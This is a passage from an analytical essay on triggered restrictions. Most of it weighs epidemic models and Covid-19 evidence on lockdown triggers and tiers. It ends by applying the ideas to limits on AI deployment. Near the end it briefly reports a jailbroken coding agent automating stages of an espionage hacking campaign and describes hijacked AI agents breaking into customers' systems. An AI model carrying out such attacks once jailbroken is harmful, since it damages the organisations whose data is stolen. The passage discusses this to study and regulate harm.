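Britain could provide about 5,000 intensive-care beds in an emergency. The last row exaggerates the benefit of the rule because it assumes that nobody would become more careful without being told to, which Ferguson and colleagues called unlikely.

The epidemic goes far past the trigger in every row. A patient in this simulation spends ten days in intensive care, so 100 new patients a week would fill about 140 beds. With a trigger of 100 new patients a week, the peak is 1,800 beds.

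The reason is delay. Suppose weekly cases per 100,000 people grow by 50 percent a week, from 60 to 90, 135, 203 and 304. A trigger of 100 is first passed at 135. If the restriction takes two weeks to show up in the count, cases reach 304 before they start to fall, which is three times the trigger. In general, if cases multiply by g each week and the delay is d weeks, then

peak = cases when the restriction starts × g^d

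Here this is 135 × 1.5² = 304. The overshoot, g^d, grows quickly with both the speed of the epidemic and the delay:

| Growth per week | One-week delay | Two-week delay | Three-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 100% | 2 | 4 | 8 |

A weekly count adds further delay, since cases may already be almost 50 percent above the trigger when the first count above it comes in. To be sure of keeping cases below 300 in this example, the trigger would have to be about 89, or about 37 if cases doubled every week. A trigger that works for one variant of a virus can therefore be much too high for a faster-spreading one.

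The formula also accounts for the gap in the British simulation. Ferguson and colleagues estimate that a measure takes two to three weeks to affect hospital numbers. If infections double every five days, as they assumed for the infections that seeded the epidemic, cases grow 7- to 18-fold during that delay. The peak of 1,800 beds is within that range, at about 13 times the 140 beds implied by the trigger.

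On 10 March 2020, Britain's scientific advisers discussed a real trigger, which was to act once there were 300 patients in intensive care, according to a document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). There were 17 that day, and the advisers expected 100 within ten days and 300 shortly after. That means doubling about every four days. If that pace had continued after the trigger, there would have been around 3,600 patients after two weeks and around 12,000 after three, more than twice the number of beds. People's own caution would probably have slowed the growth, but a trigger of 300 left little room for error.

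Delay has a similar effect when cases fall, and this leads to cycles. Suppose the restriction reduces cases by 30 percent a week and the government lifts it once they are below 50. After the peak of 304, the weekly numbers are 213, 149, 104, 73, 51 and 36, and the restriction ends. Cases keep falling for two more weeks, to 18, then grow by 50 percent a week again. Five weeks later they pass 100, reaching 133, and the restriction returns, but cases rise to 299 before it has any effect. The cycle takes 15 weeks, and the restriction is in force for 8 of them.

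Different triggers would change how high cases get, but they would barely change how much of the time people live under the restriction. Over a full cycle, the falls have to cancel out the rises. If s is the share of time in force, this means

s × ln(1/0.7) = (1 − s) × ln(1.5)

and s is 53 percent whatever the triggers are. This would explain why Ferguson and colleagues found that the level at which measures ended made no difference to the share of time in force. It would also explain why raising the starting trigger from 60 to 400 reduced that share only from 78 to 71 percent. (The small drop probably comes from immunity, since more people catch the disease when the trigger is higher.) A low trigger therefore looks like a good deal. It led to less than a quarter of the deaths for only slightly more time under restrictions.

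Real cycles should be gentler than in this example, because people grow more careful as cases rise and relax as they fall. In the model by Chakrabarti and colleagues, people adjust their private distancing to the government's policy, which keeps the reproduction number at one and prevents repeated waves.

### Infections prevented and infections postponed

The disease comes back if a restriction ends while most people are still susceptible and no vaccine or treatment has arrived, as in McAdams's example of an early lockdown. If the initial reproduction number is 3 and 5 percent of the population is immune, the reproduction number returns to 2.85 when the restriction ends.

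A stronger restriction can save fewer lives than a weaker one if it is temporary. Ferguson and colleagues simulated several combinations of three-month measures that begin after 100 intensive-care cases. Deaths fell by 31 percent when people with symptoms isolated and their households quarantined, but by only 13 percent when everyone also reduced their contacts. General distancing prevented more infections at first, but it left more people susceptible when it ended, so the second wave was larger. The best combination reduced deaths by 49 percent. It added four months of distancing only for people over 70, which protected those most likely to die while others became immune.

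Still, a temporary restriction can prevent some infections for good, even without a vaccine. In the earlier example without restrictions, about 94 percent of people catch the disease, although 67 percent is enough for herd immunity. The extra 27 percent get infected only because so many people are infectious when the population reaches herd immunity. A restriction that kept people apart from that point until the disease died out could spare all of them, but the same restriction at the start of the epidemic would spare almost nobody.

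When a vaccine is a century away, Phelan and Toda's planner encourages people to be active before herd immunity and discourages them afterwards, so that the epidemic ends sooner and kills fewer people. In the simplest version of the model by Eichenbaum and colleagues, the policy saves lives in much the same way. It lowers deaths from 0.27 to 0.21 percent of the population, which means that about 42 percent of people get infected rather than 54 percent. Herd immunity in that model requires 31 percent to be infected, so the policy prevents about half of the infections beyond that threshold.

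Postponing infections can also save lives even if the total number of infections stays the same, because hospitals can treat more people if they don't all fall ill in the same month. This is why the best policy saves about three times as many lives when hospitals can fill up as when they always have room.

Postponing an infection until after a vaccine arrives prevents it. If a vaccine has a 1 in 52 chance of arriving each week, delaying an infection by three months has a 22 percent chance of preventing it, and delaying it by six months has a 40 percent chance. As with withholding an AI model, the benefit of delay depends on what protection arrives in the meantime.

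The low death tolls in the British simulation depend on this too. The tolls cover only two years, and most people have still not had the disease by the end. Ferguson and colleagues thought a vaccine might take 18 months or more. They warned that stopping the measures without a vaccine could lead to an epidemic about as large as if there had been no measures. In that case, the rule with a trigger of 100 would have postponed most of the 510,000 deaths rather than prevented them.

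A government may also stop too soon because the restrictions are unpopular. In the last version of the model by Eichenbaum and colleagues, ending them after 12 weeks raises consumption by about 17 percent at first. Infections then surge, people cut back again, and the economy enters a second recession. Many more people die than if the government had kept the restrictions in place. If the government instead does nothing until infections peak in week 33, it then has to be extremely strict, and far more people die than with an early start, though fewer than with no policy.

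### When people adapt to the rule

People's behaviour partly determines the growth rate, which the arithmetic of triggers above treats as fixed. In *Spatial-SIR with Network Structure and Behavior*, Bisin and Moro (2021) test on-off lockdown rules in a simulated city of 26,600 people who meet at home, at work or school and around town. Some people and firms withdraw voluntarily when infections rise. A lockdown stops people meeting around town and closes half of the workplaces and schools.

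Without a lockdown, 32 percent of the population is ill at the peak and 77 percent eventually catch the disease. If the government locks down when 5 percent are infected and reopens for good when the number falls back to 5 percent, the highest peak is 15 percent and comes after the reopening, in the second wave. About 72 percent still get infected in total. If the government waits until 2 percent to reopen, the second wave reaches only about 5 percent, which triggers another lockdown, and a third, smaller wave follows. In total, 64 percent get infected, so in this model reopening later prevents some infections rather than only postponing them.

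Local triggers can do even better. When Bisin and Moro divide the city into 25 neighbourhoods that each lock down at 5 percent and reopen at 2 percent, only 34 percent of people ever get infected. This works because everyone in the simulation works or studies in their own neighbourhood. If just 5 percent of workers and students go elsewhere, the peak rises sharply. Commuters could cause the same problem for district-by-district rules such as Germany's.

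Bisin and Moro then ask what happens if the government ignores people's own caution when it designs the rule. This is an example of the *Lucas critique*. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change how they make decisions when policy changes the conditions they face, so a model based on their past behaviour can wrongly predict the effects of a new policy.

In the simulation, the government locks down at 3.5 percent infected and expects a peak of about 13 percent, which it considers acceptable. The actual peak is about 8 percent, because people have also been avoiding each other without being told to. The government sees that contacts are lower than it thought and concludes that they will stay low. On this basis, it calculates that it can reopen at about 1 percent and have a second peak of 13 percent. But people were careful only because many others were infected. Bisin and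 Moro assume that the share of people willing to go out is

(0.001/I)^0.12

where I is the share of people who are infected but have no symptoms, and everyone goes out if I is below 0.1 percent. At 8 percent infected, 59 percent of people go out. At 1 percent, 76 percent do. The second wave therefore spreads faster than the government expected and peaks at 14 percent. The lockdown was stricter than necessary in the first wave, when hospitals had beds to spare, and the reopening fills them beyond the planned limit in the second.

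The mistake is small in this case, 14 percent compared with 13. It is bigger with separate lockdowns in nine neighbourhoods, where the second peak is about 9 percent instead of the planned 6.3. With a lockdown at 5 percent, the second peak is close to the target, partly because more people are already immune. Lucas's criticism may also apply to this model, because people in it react to the number of infections by a fixed formula and can't change their behaviour in anticipation of a lockdown. If they could, a published trigger could make them more careful as cases approached it, or make them go out while they were still allowed to.

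### Lockdown for everyone or quarantine for the infected

If people already protect themselves, a lockdown may not add much. The clearest case is Phelan and Toda's model of Covid-19, in which 24 percent of the population is infected at the peak if nobody changes their behaviour, but under 7 percent if people choose their own precautions. With those precautions, the epidemic's harm to society is equivalent to a permanent loss of about 1.8 percent of consumption. The best possible lockdown reduces this loss by less than a tenth.

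This result assumes that each early case leads to 2.5 more, that 0.27 percent of infected people die, and that a vaccine arrives after about a year on average. It also assumes that immunity lasts for life, though Phelan and Toda acknowledge that immunity to Covid-19 turned out to fade. Forty percent of infected people find out that they are infected. Everyone else who might be infected has some reason to be careful, because they may still be susceptible. Phelan and Toda based the cost of death on Sweden's experience without a compulsory lockdown.

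Quarantine helps much more. In the main version, people who know that they are infected carry on as normal. In another version, they isolate as soon as they are diagnosed. This cuts their contacts while infectious by only 60 percent, because many people pass on the virus before they have symptoms. With 40 percent of infections diagnosed, the initial reproduction number is

2.5 × (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 1) = 1.9

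The 60 percent of infected people who don't know they are infected still spread the disease as before, but the benefit to society is large. If tests found every infection, the reproduction number would be 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, the epidemic would hardly get started, and nobody else would need to be careful. But testing without quarantine can do harm, because people who learn that they are infected stop taking precautions. In the model, both deaths and the total loss then rise as testing improves.

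General restrictions help much more in other models. In *Optimal Mitigation Policies in a Pandemic* (Jones, Philippon and Venkateswaran, 2020), private caution lowers deaths from 2.5 percent to about 1.75 percent of the people initially susceptible. The planner lowers them to 0.15 percent by suppressing the disease, but consumption initially falls by around 25 percent. The model assumes a death rate of 1 percent among cases, nearly four times Phelan and Toda's figure. In the model by Farboodi and Jarosch, policy removes more than a third of the total loss from the epidemic. Phelan and Toda's result on lockdowns therefore seems to hold for a fairly mild disease that people already take seriously. Their result also concerns overall welfare, so a lockdown could save many lives in their model and still add little to welfare, because the harm it does nearly offsets the benefit.

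The case for quarantine is more robust. Eichenbaum and colleagues find that there would be no real recession and very few deaths if the planner, like Korinek and Bethune's, knew who was infected and could isolate only those people. No test could provide that knowledge in early 2020, but Phelan and Toda's version of quarantine needs to find only some of the infections. Alvarez and colleagues conclude that testing, tracing and quarantine work best together with a lockdown. One practical reason, given in Report 9, is that tracing becomes more feasible once case numbers have come down.

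## What triggered restrictions did during Covid-19

The models differ on how much a lockdown adds when people are already careful, and Covid-19 gave researchers a chance to measure the effect. A triggered restriction reduces harm only if it makes people go out less, if fewer contacts lead to fewer infections, and if the trigger switches it on and off at useful times. Most studies cover one or two of these conditions, and very few test the trigger.

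### Orders and voluntary caution

In March 2020, Americans stopped going to shops and restaurants at about the same time as states and counties ordered them to stay at home. To separate the effect of fear from that of the orders, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) compared neighbouring places with different rules. The published version, *Fear, lockdown, and diversion* (2021), uses mobile-phone records of visits to more than 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries. It looks at commuting zones (areas where people live and work) that cross a state or county border. People on both sides of the border face much the same outbreak, so a difference in visits should come mostly from the orders.

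Similar businesses lost similar shares of their customers whether or not their county had a shelter-in-place order, according to NBER's study summary *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business* (2020). Visits started to fall before the orders and depended strongly on how many people in the county had died of Covid-19. Customers also moved from large, busy shops to quieter ones in the same industry, though no order required it. When states lifted their orders, visits recovered only modestly.

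The orders did move customers from "nonessential" businesses to "essential" ones, and from restaurants and bars to grocers and other food shops. This is *leakage*, the movement of restricted activity to places, firms or forms that the restriction does not cover. Buying dinner at a supermarket is probably safer than eating it in a crowded restaurant, so the leakage would have cancelled only part of the benefit. But an estimate based only on the drop in restaurant visits would have overstated the fall in contacts.

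A border comparison can understate an order's effect if the order also reduces visits in the next county, by frightening people there or closing the offices where they work. Shopping trips across the border make the comparison overstate the effect, because they add visits on the side without an order.

An order can also prevent only trips that people would otherwise have made. In the *Economics and Epidemics* model, people skip any outing that is worth less to them than the risk of infection, and an order sets a minimum value for everyone's outings. If susceptible people already hold themselves to a higher minimum, the order changes nothing for them. So a small effect in spring 2020, when fear was highest, doesn't show that an order would do little once people had grown less careful.

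Orders look much more important in a study of US states by Chernozhukov, Kasahara and Schrimpf (2020), *Causal Impact of Masks, Policies, Behavior on Early Covid-19 Pandemic*. It uses Google's data on visits to different kinds of places between March and early June 2020 to estimate how much these visits depended on state policies and how much on information about recent cases and deaths. In the main results, policies explain more than half of the fall in visits. However, the estimate changes a lot if people also respond to national case numbers and not only to those in their own state.

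| Visits to | Fall due to all policies together, if people follow state cases | Fall if they also follow national cases |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 28 points | 12 points |
| Shops and recreation | 38 points | 17 points |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 29 points | 21 points |
| Public transport stations | 37 points | 17 points |

In a typical state, visits to public transport stations fell to about 50 percent below normal, so policies account for roughly three-quarters of the fall in one version and a third in the other. The two versions differ mainly because of school closures. About 80 percent of states closed their schools within a day or two of 15 March, just as the national news was getting worse, so comparing states can hardly separate the effect of the closures from the effect of the news. Maloney and Taskin, whose work Chernozhukov and colleagues cite, also used Google's data and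 found a much smaller role for policy. They attributed about 8 points of a 60-point drop in workplace visits to policy and 40 points to information about cases.

State data can also understate the effect of orders, because many counties acted before their states did. *Economics and Epidemics* finds that on some dates, looking only at state orders would give the wrong rules for nearly a quarter of the people in its sample. People obeying a county order would then seem to be staying home by choice.

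The border comparison is probably the more convincing of the two designs, because it doesn't require guessing which news people were following. Most of the fall in activity in spring 2020 seems to have been voluntary, and orders added a smaller amount that nobody has measured precisely.

This doesn't make restrictions pointless. As Syverson noted in an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, people who are cautious by choice still don't fully account for the harm they could cause others. The value of the orders depends on whether the contacts they prevented were the ones that spread the disease, which can't be determined from data on shop visits.

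### Fewer contacts and fewer infections

Chernozhukov and colleagues also estimated how policies and behaviour affected the growth in confirmed cases two weeks later and in deaths three weeks later. They then simulated what would have happened by about the end of May 2020 under different policies. The ranges in brackets are 90 percent confidence intervals.

| Change in policy | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
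| No business closures | 40% more (17 to 78) | 40% more (1 to 97) |
| No stay-at-home orders | 37% more (6 to 63) | Between 7% fewer and 50% more |
| Masks for employees in every state from 14 March | 21% fewer (9 to 32) | 34% fewer (19 to 47) |

The increase is only 40 percent, even though cases can double in less than a week, because people in the simulation respond to the danger. Without the closures, cases rise faster at first, so more people stay at home and growth slows again.

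Mask rules hardly changed where people went, so if they worked, they did so by making each contact less risky. They also cost businesses little. The estimate for masks is the most reliable in the table because states introduced mask rules at quite different times. The results for closures and stay-at-home orders are much less robust. Under other assumptions about timing and information, the estimated effect of stay-at-home orders could be zero. For schools, the study could not rule out either a large effect or a negligible one.

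Chernozhukov and colleagues cite two other studies with far higher estimates. Pei, Kandula and Shaman simulated what would have happened if US counties had introduced all their measures one or two weeks earlier, and found less than half as many cases and deaths. Cho estimated that Sweden, which relied mainly on recommendations, would have had 75 percent fewer cases with a stricter lockdown. Cho's method compares Sweden with a weighted mix of other countries, so the estimate depends on how well that mix represents Sweden under a stricter lockdown.

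Hardly anyone doubts that fewer contacts mean fewer infections in the following weeks. It is much harder to tell whether those infections were prevented or only delayed, because these studies cover only a few months. *Economics and Epidemics* tries to answer this with a model that projects several years ahead. It fits the model to daily data on business visits, hours worked, cases and deaths from February to July 2020 in 921 US counties, which have about 80 percent of the population.

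The model projects about 620,000 deaths in the first year and 1.25 million in total if the US had lifted all restrictions that summer and no vaccine had ever arrived. Once its economic cost is included, a lockdown rule tied to each county's infections would hardly have improved on this outcome, because people's own caution already keeps infections from going far beyond the level needed for herd immunity.

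With a vaccine certain to arrive in a year, the best rule instead holds activity at about the level of a stay-at-home order for two to four months, until infections are rare, and then at around 60 percent of normal until the vaccine comes. The result is similar if the vaccine is six months or two years away, but if it is more than four years away, the best rule is again to do almost nothing.

The model also covers the case in which the virus dies out once infections fall low enough, or testing and tracing can then contain it. In that case, a strict early lockdown saves lives and raises output over the year, but the trigger has to be very low. The full lockdown applies once a county has between 212 and 883 infectious people per million, depending on how far infections have to fall. This corresponds to about 3 to 11 reported cases per million a day. Germany's trigger of 100 weekly cases per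 100,000 comes to about 143 per million a day, at least 13 times as high. A trigger like that could limit an outbreak but would be far too late for a policy of elimination, even if German tests found a larger share of infections.

These are projections from five months of data, and they assume that people who recover stay immune. Vaccines arrived within months, though, so the scenario with a vaccine a year away is the most useful for judging the 2020 restrictions.

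### Coloured regions and tiers

Italy introduced its triggered system on 6 November 2020. It classed each region as yellow, orange or red using 21 indicators of transmission, the burden on hospitals and older people, and how well the region could monitor the epidemic. *Impact of tiered restrictions on human activities and the epidemiology* (Manica, Guzzetta and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules for each colour. Yellow regions had a curfew from 10 p.m., and restaurants stopped serving at 6 p.m. In orange regions, restaurants closed except for takeaway and people couldn't leave their municipality. In red regions, people had to stay at home all day and most shops closed.

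The reproduction number fell by 13 to 19 percent in Italy's yellow provinces, 27 to 38 percent in orange ones and 36 to 45 percent in red ones. By late November it was about one in the yellow provinces and clearly below one in the others. Manica and colleagues estimate that Italy avoided about 24,500 hospital admissions in under three weeks, or 36 percent of the total.

That estimate assumes that the reproduction number would otherwise have stayed where it was in early November. But infections were rising fast, and people might well have become more careful even without the new rules. The government had also tightened national restrictions three times in October, and some of their effect may have come later. Manica and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the rules from that of voluntary caution. It also can't measure effects across borders. For example, people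 in a yellow province may have stayed at home because the region next door had turned red.

England introduced three tiers on 14 October 2020. Tier 1 limited gatherings to six people and closed pubs at 10 p.m. Tier 2 also restricted meetings between households, and tier 3 closed many pubs and other venues. The government placed areas in tiers according to local infections, but these decisions were partly political. In *Association of tiered restrictions and a second lockdown with COVID-19 deaths*, Davies, Barnard and colleagues (2021) found that their model could not predict the tier of two regions, and gave this as an example of how hard political decisions are to predict.

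| Study | Lowest tier | Middle tier | Strictest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Manica and colleagues | 13–19% | 27–38% | 36–45% |
| England, Laydon and colleagues | None | 6% | 23% |
| England, Davies and colleagues | Not estimated | 2% | 10% |

The table gives the estimated reduction in the reproduction number. The middle row comes from *Modelling the impact of the tier system on SARS-CoV-2 transmission* (Laydon, Mishra and colleagues, 2021), a study of 310 local authorities. On average, the reproduction number fell about 15 percent, from 1.3 just before the tiers to 1.1 two weeks later. But transmission had begun to decline in late September, so Laydon and colleagues estimated a national trend and credited the tiers only with any reduction beyond it.

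Italy's rules were stricter, but the difference in method probably also explains part of the gap. If a study credited England's tiers with the whole drop from 1.3 to 1.1, they would look much more effective than they do in the table. The English method also has problems. The tiers lasted only three weeks before a national lockdown, so Laydon and colleagues assigned earlier local restrictions to the tier they most resembled. Their model also assumes that a tier can't increase transmission, and they describe the results as associations rather than proof of cause.

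Davies and colleagues used mobility data and a survey of social contacts to estimate how much transmission should have fallen. This method avoids waiting for hospital data, but it can miss changes that don't affect how people move, such as keeping further apart. The difference between the two English estimates can determine whether an epidemic keeps growing. If each case leads to 1.3 more, a 23 percent cut is just enough to stop growth, while after a 10 percent cut each case still leads to 1.17 more.

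Portugal had the simplest trigger. From 24 November 2020, each municipality's tier depended only on its reported cases over 14 days, with cut-offs at 240, 480 and 960 per 100,000 inhabitants. Higher tiers brought longer curfews, compulsory home working and earlier closing times. *Is a tiered restrictions system an effective intervention for COVID-19 control?* (Moniz, Soares and colleagues, 2024) found that weekly cases grew by 15 percent in the lowest tier and 6 percent in the next. They fell by 11 percent in the top two tiers, which the study combined because they had the same rules.

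Case counts both triggered the restrictions and measured their effect, which can make a trigger look effective when it does nothing. Suppose a town averages 450 cases per 100,000 people over a fortnight, but by chance has 550 in one fortnight and moves up a tier. If cases then return to the average, an effect called regression to the mean, they fall by 18 percent and the rules seem to have worked.

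When Moniz and colleagues analysed the top two tiers separately, growth slowed more in the higher one, although its rules were no stricter. They suggest that people in the higher tier may have been more afraid of infection, but regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. The rules can't explain this difference, so they may not explain all of the difference between the other tiers.

None of these studies compares triggered restrictions with fixed ones that were equally strict on average. England replaced its tiers with a national lockdown on 5 November, which Davies and colleagues estimate reduced the reproduction number by 22 percent. *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions* records that admissions fell or levelled off in every region during the lockdown. But the lockdown was stricter than most of the tiers, so these results support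 stricter restrictions without being evidence against triggered ones.

### Choosing an indicator in Austin

The closest thing to a test of triggers comes from Austin, Texas, where a city task force chose hospital admissions as its indicator. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes the system, which has guided local policy since May 2020. Its four stages range from recommendations to a shelter-in-place order. In the tested version, the three stricter stages start when the seven-day average of daily admissions passes 10, 20 and 120, in an area of about 2.2 million people.

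They chose these numbers by simulation, aiming to keep restrictions as light as possible while leaving at least a 95 percent chance that Covid-19 patients would never need more than the 331 intensive-care beds available. They then ran the same simulated epidemic 300 times with each of several triggers, covering the year from October 2020.

| Trigger | Typical (median) days under the strictest rules | Chance of running out of intensive-care beds |
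|---|---|---|
| Austin's admissions trigger, four stages | 14 | 2.7% |
| Admissions, two stages only | 65 | 1.7% |
| Admissions, set to protect hospital beds in general | 0 | 20% |
| Share of intensive-care beds in use, as in France | 39 | 38% |
| New cases, as the Harvard Global Health Institute proposed | 42 | 0% |

The French rule starts a lockdown only when Covid-19 patients fill 60 percent of intensive-care beds, by which time many more infected people will soon need hospital care. As a result, Austin spends longer in lockdown than under its own rule and is still far more likely to run out of beds. The two-stage rule is safe but requires more than four times as many days of lockdown, because it has no stage between moderate limits and a shelter-in-place order.

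Austin's trigger has an advantage in this comparison because Yang and colleagues tuned it to the simulation but took the French and Harvard numbers from elsewhere. The simulation also assumes that each stage cuts transmission by a fixed amount. If nobody were immune, the reproduction number would be 2.29 in the mildest stage and 1.02 in the strictest, which is 55 percent lower. These figures come from hospital admissions in Austin between February and October 2020, when people were reacting to the danger as well as to the rules, so they include the effect of voluntary caution. The same rules might do much less in a tired or unworried population.

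Some evidence suggests that people tired of the restrictions. Manica and colleagues saw a possible decline in compliance in Italy's red regions within three weeks, and *Evidence of pandemic fatigue associated with stricter tiered COVID-19 restrictions* links fatigue to the stricter Italian tiers. If people gradually stop following a restriction, a model that assumes its effect stays constant will underestimate how long it has to last.

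### What the indicators missed

A count of cases depends on testing as well as infection. Suppose that 1,000 people per 100,000 catch the disease each week and tests find 20 percent of them, so the reported rate is 200. If the authorities double testing and find 40 percent, the rate rises to 400 and passes a trigger of 300, although the epidemic hasn't changed. The reported rate can also understate a surge when infections rise so fast that laboratories can't keep up, which is when a trigger is most needed. Moniz and colleagues suspect that people in Portugal got tested before Christmas so they could visit their families, which would have raised the case rate and could have moved a municipality into a stricter tier.

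Deaths depend less on testing but come too late. Yang and colleagues put the average course of a fatal case at three weeks, and reporting takes more time. The number of patients in hospital also depends on how long they stay, which changes with the age of those falling ill. New admissions avoid most of these problems, and the Austin team judged them the clearest early sign of a surge. They still lag behind infections, and that delay adds to the overshoot.

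Admissions can also be misleading, because an outbreak in a few nursing homes can fill many beds without much spread in the rest of the city. *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, an earlier study of Austin, warns that such outbreaks could set off unnecessary lockdowns. Italy's 21 indicators made its system less dependent on any one number, but some were out of date. For example, the estimated reproduction number described transmission 14 days before each assessment.

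A trigger also gives officials a reason to influence the indicator. In Italy, regional health authorities collected data used in deciding whether their own region would close. A mayor who wants to keep restaurants open can test fewer people, delay a report or argue about which cases belong to the town. California's adjustment for testing was meant to remove the incentive to test less. None of these studies tests whether officials did any of these things. Hospital admissions are harder to hold down because seriously ill people go to hospital anyway, but someone still has to decide who counts as a Covid-19 patient.

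### Why the reviews disagree

In a review of studies, first published in 2022, the economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke concluded that the lockdowns of spring 2020 had done little to reduce deaths from Covid-19. In 2023, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, reviewed the evidence on masks, distancing and other measures and concluded that strict combinations of them had been effective in reducing transmission.

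The two reviews measure different things. Herby, Jonung and Hanke looked at deaths, and at what compulsory rules added to recommendations and people's own caution. The Royal Society looked mainly at infections and transmission, and at whole packages of measures. If most of the fall in contact was voluntary, a compulsory rule can add little even though distancing as a whole saves many lives. The conclusion also depends on which outcome is measured. Chernozhukov and colleagues estimate that removing stay-at-home orders clearly increases cases, but their range for the effect on deaths includes zero. A reviewer who accepted only evidence on deaths could find no proven effect, while one who accepted evidence on cases would count the orders as a success.

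The two reviews also rely on different kinds of studies. Herby, Jonung and Hanke excluded studies that compare actual outcomes with a model's forecast, because such forecasts often leave out voluntary caution and so exaggerate the benefit of a lockdown. This is a fair criticism of Report 9 and, to some extent, of the estimate that Italy avoided 36 percent of admissions. But comparisons between places understate the benefit when people copy their neighbours or governments all act at once. The sceptical review is therefore more useful for judging the extra effect of orders in spring 2020, and the Royal Society's for judging whether reducing contact works.

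### How much harm the restrictions prevented

Even a clear fall in infections would not show whether total harm fell. Davies and colleagues projected that, without a vaccine, England would have 58,500 deaths from October 2020 to March 2021 with no new restrictions, 48,600 with tiers, and 36,800 with tiers and a four-week lockdown in November like the one in Wales. In their projections, an earlier lockdown led to fewer deaths than a later one up to the end of January, but more by the end of March, because more people were still susceptible when it ended. Davies and colleagues say that in practice the government would probably have stepped in again before that happened.

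The benefit of a short lockdown also depends on what happens afterwards. It prevented about a fifth of hospital admissions over the six months in the main projection, but only 9 percent if immunity faded and people met more in winter.

Vaccination in Britain began in December 2020, so some of the infections that restrictions postponed that autumn may never have happened. This is the best reason to think that the restrictions of late 2020 reduced total deaths rather than only delaying them. The argument is much weaker for a restriction that ended several months before vaccines were widely available, unless other measures kept infections low until then.

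These projections also include only the harm from Covid-19. Moniz and colleagues cite an estimate that people in Portugal lost 7 percent of their annual income during the first lockdown. Davies and colleagues leave out lost schooling and delayed treatment for other illnesses. A restriction could save many lives and still do more harm than good if a milder one, such as a mask rule, would have saved nearly as many.

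There is strong evidence that less contact reduces infection, and moderate evidence that compulsory rules reduced contact further. Restrictions probably lowered total deaths when they held infections down until people could be vaccinated. But the case for tying restrictions to an indicator still rests mainly on simulations, because no study has compared a real trigger with a fixed restriction of the same average strictness.

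## The harm AI deployment imposes on others

*Deployment* means making a model available to customers or inside the company that built it. The first premise of the argument for triggered limits on AI is that deployment harms people whose interests the developer doesn't take into account, and that this harm grows as AI becomes more capable.

AI deployment could harm outsiders in at least three ways. Some harm rises with use, as when criminals use a model for fraud or a faulty AI system injures a bystander. Some harm spreads from one system to the next, as when hackers take over a company's AI agent and use it to break into the systems of the company's customers. And a developer that moves fast may push its rivals to hurry and take less care.

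People who catch an infection can pass it to others, so cases can multiply. Among AI harms, only those that spread between systems work this way.

### Harm that rises with use

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* describes a large espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a jailbroken version of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, automated major stages of the hacking. An organisation that loses data to such an attack doesn't start attacking others, so twice as many attackers would probably do about twice the damage, and the damage would end when they stopped.

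*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models the harm that AI use imposes on others. In the model, each user of an AI system does some expected harm to every household, for example by spreading false information, and the thousandth user adds the same amount as the first. The developer is also harmed, but no more than one household is.

Suppose there are 1,000 households, each willing to pay $100 for access to an AI system, and each user does 20 cents of harm to every household. One more user then gains a benefit worth $100 but does $200 of harm in total. The developer earns $100 from the sale and bears only 20 cents of the harm, so it sells to everyone.

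When nobody knows how harmful a system is, it can make sense to release it to a small group first, then use the results to decide whether to sell it to everyone or withdraw it. Guerreiro and colleagues call this beta testing. In their model, a developer tests voluntarily only when it expects its own share of the harm to exceed its revenue. The expected harm from each user in the example would have to exceed $100 per household before the developer ran a test, but testing first would be better for society if that harm were above about 10 cents.

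In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) ask how fast an economy should adopt a transformative technology. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may occur at some point, meaning that the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. The damage is proportional to the new technology's quality, because people would be misusing a more capable technology.

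It is worth switching a sector before any disaster if

gain from switching now > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

Here μ is the probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is how quickly the disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The loss covers all the damage and lost output from the disaster onward. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls. In the main example, μ starts at 20 percent, and a disaster, if there is one, takes an average of 20 years to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, μ is about 8 percent, and after 40 years it is about 3 percent.

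Adoption should therefore start with the least dangerous sectors and speed up later. If half of sectors cannot switch back and the damage is one to five times a sector's output, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 years when it adds 1.8 points. Adoption takes longer in the second case because being stuck with the faster-improving technology would do more damage.

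Firms adopt too quickly because they count only part of the damage. In one illustration, they count only the square root, so they treat damage of four times output as if it were twice output. Under the model's formulas, they then reach full adoption after about 31 years instead of 43 for the slower technology, and after about 40 instead of 59 for the faster one. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

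These dates depend on guesses, such as the 20 percent, which is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Guerreiro and colleagues describe a model by Joshua Gans in which society learns from use, which can justify faster adoption if adoption is easy to reverse. Early users would then help others as well as harm them, a little like people whose infection adds to herd immunity.

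### Harm that spreads between systems

Computer viruses are the nearest thing in software to an infectious disease. The IBM researchers Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, who published a model in 1991, were among the first to study them with the methods of epidemiology, according to Prakash and colleagues. As with human diseases, the reproduction number determines whether a virus spreads. If an infected computer infects one other every five weeks on average and its owner cleans it after four weeks, each case leads to 0.8 more and the virus dies out. If cleaning takes ten weeks, each case leads to two more and the virus spreads.

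Computer viruses spread less than many people had feared. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), a follow-up study of incidents in a large group of PCs, found that only a small fraction of known viruses had ever appeared there, partly because many fell below the epidemic threshold. Those that did spread grew more slowly than exponentially, which the study attributes to people exchanging software mostly with others nearby. In *Computers and epidemiology* (1993), Kephart, White and Chess concluded that organisations could contain viruses and pointed to the value of central reporting and response. In *Modeling infection methods of computer malware in the presence of vaccinations*, Yom-Tov, Levy and Rubin later extended the SIR model to two common ways malware infects computers and tested it on real data.

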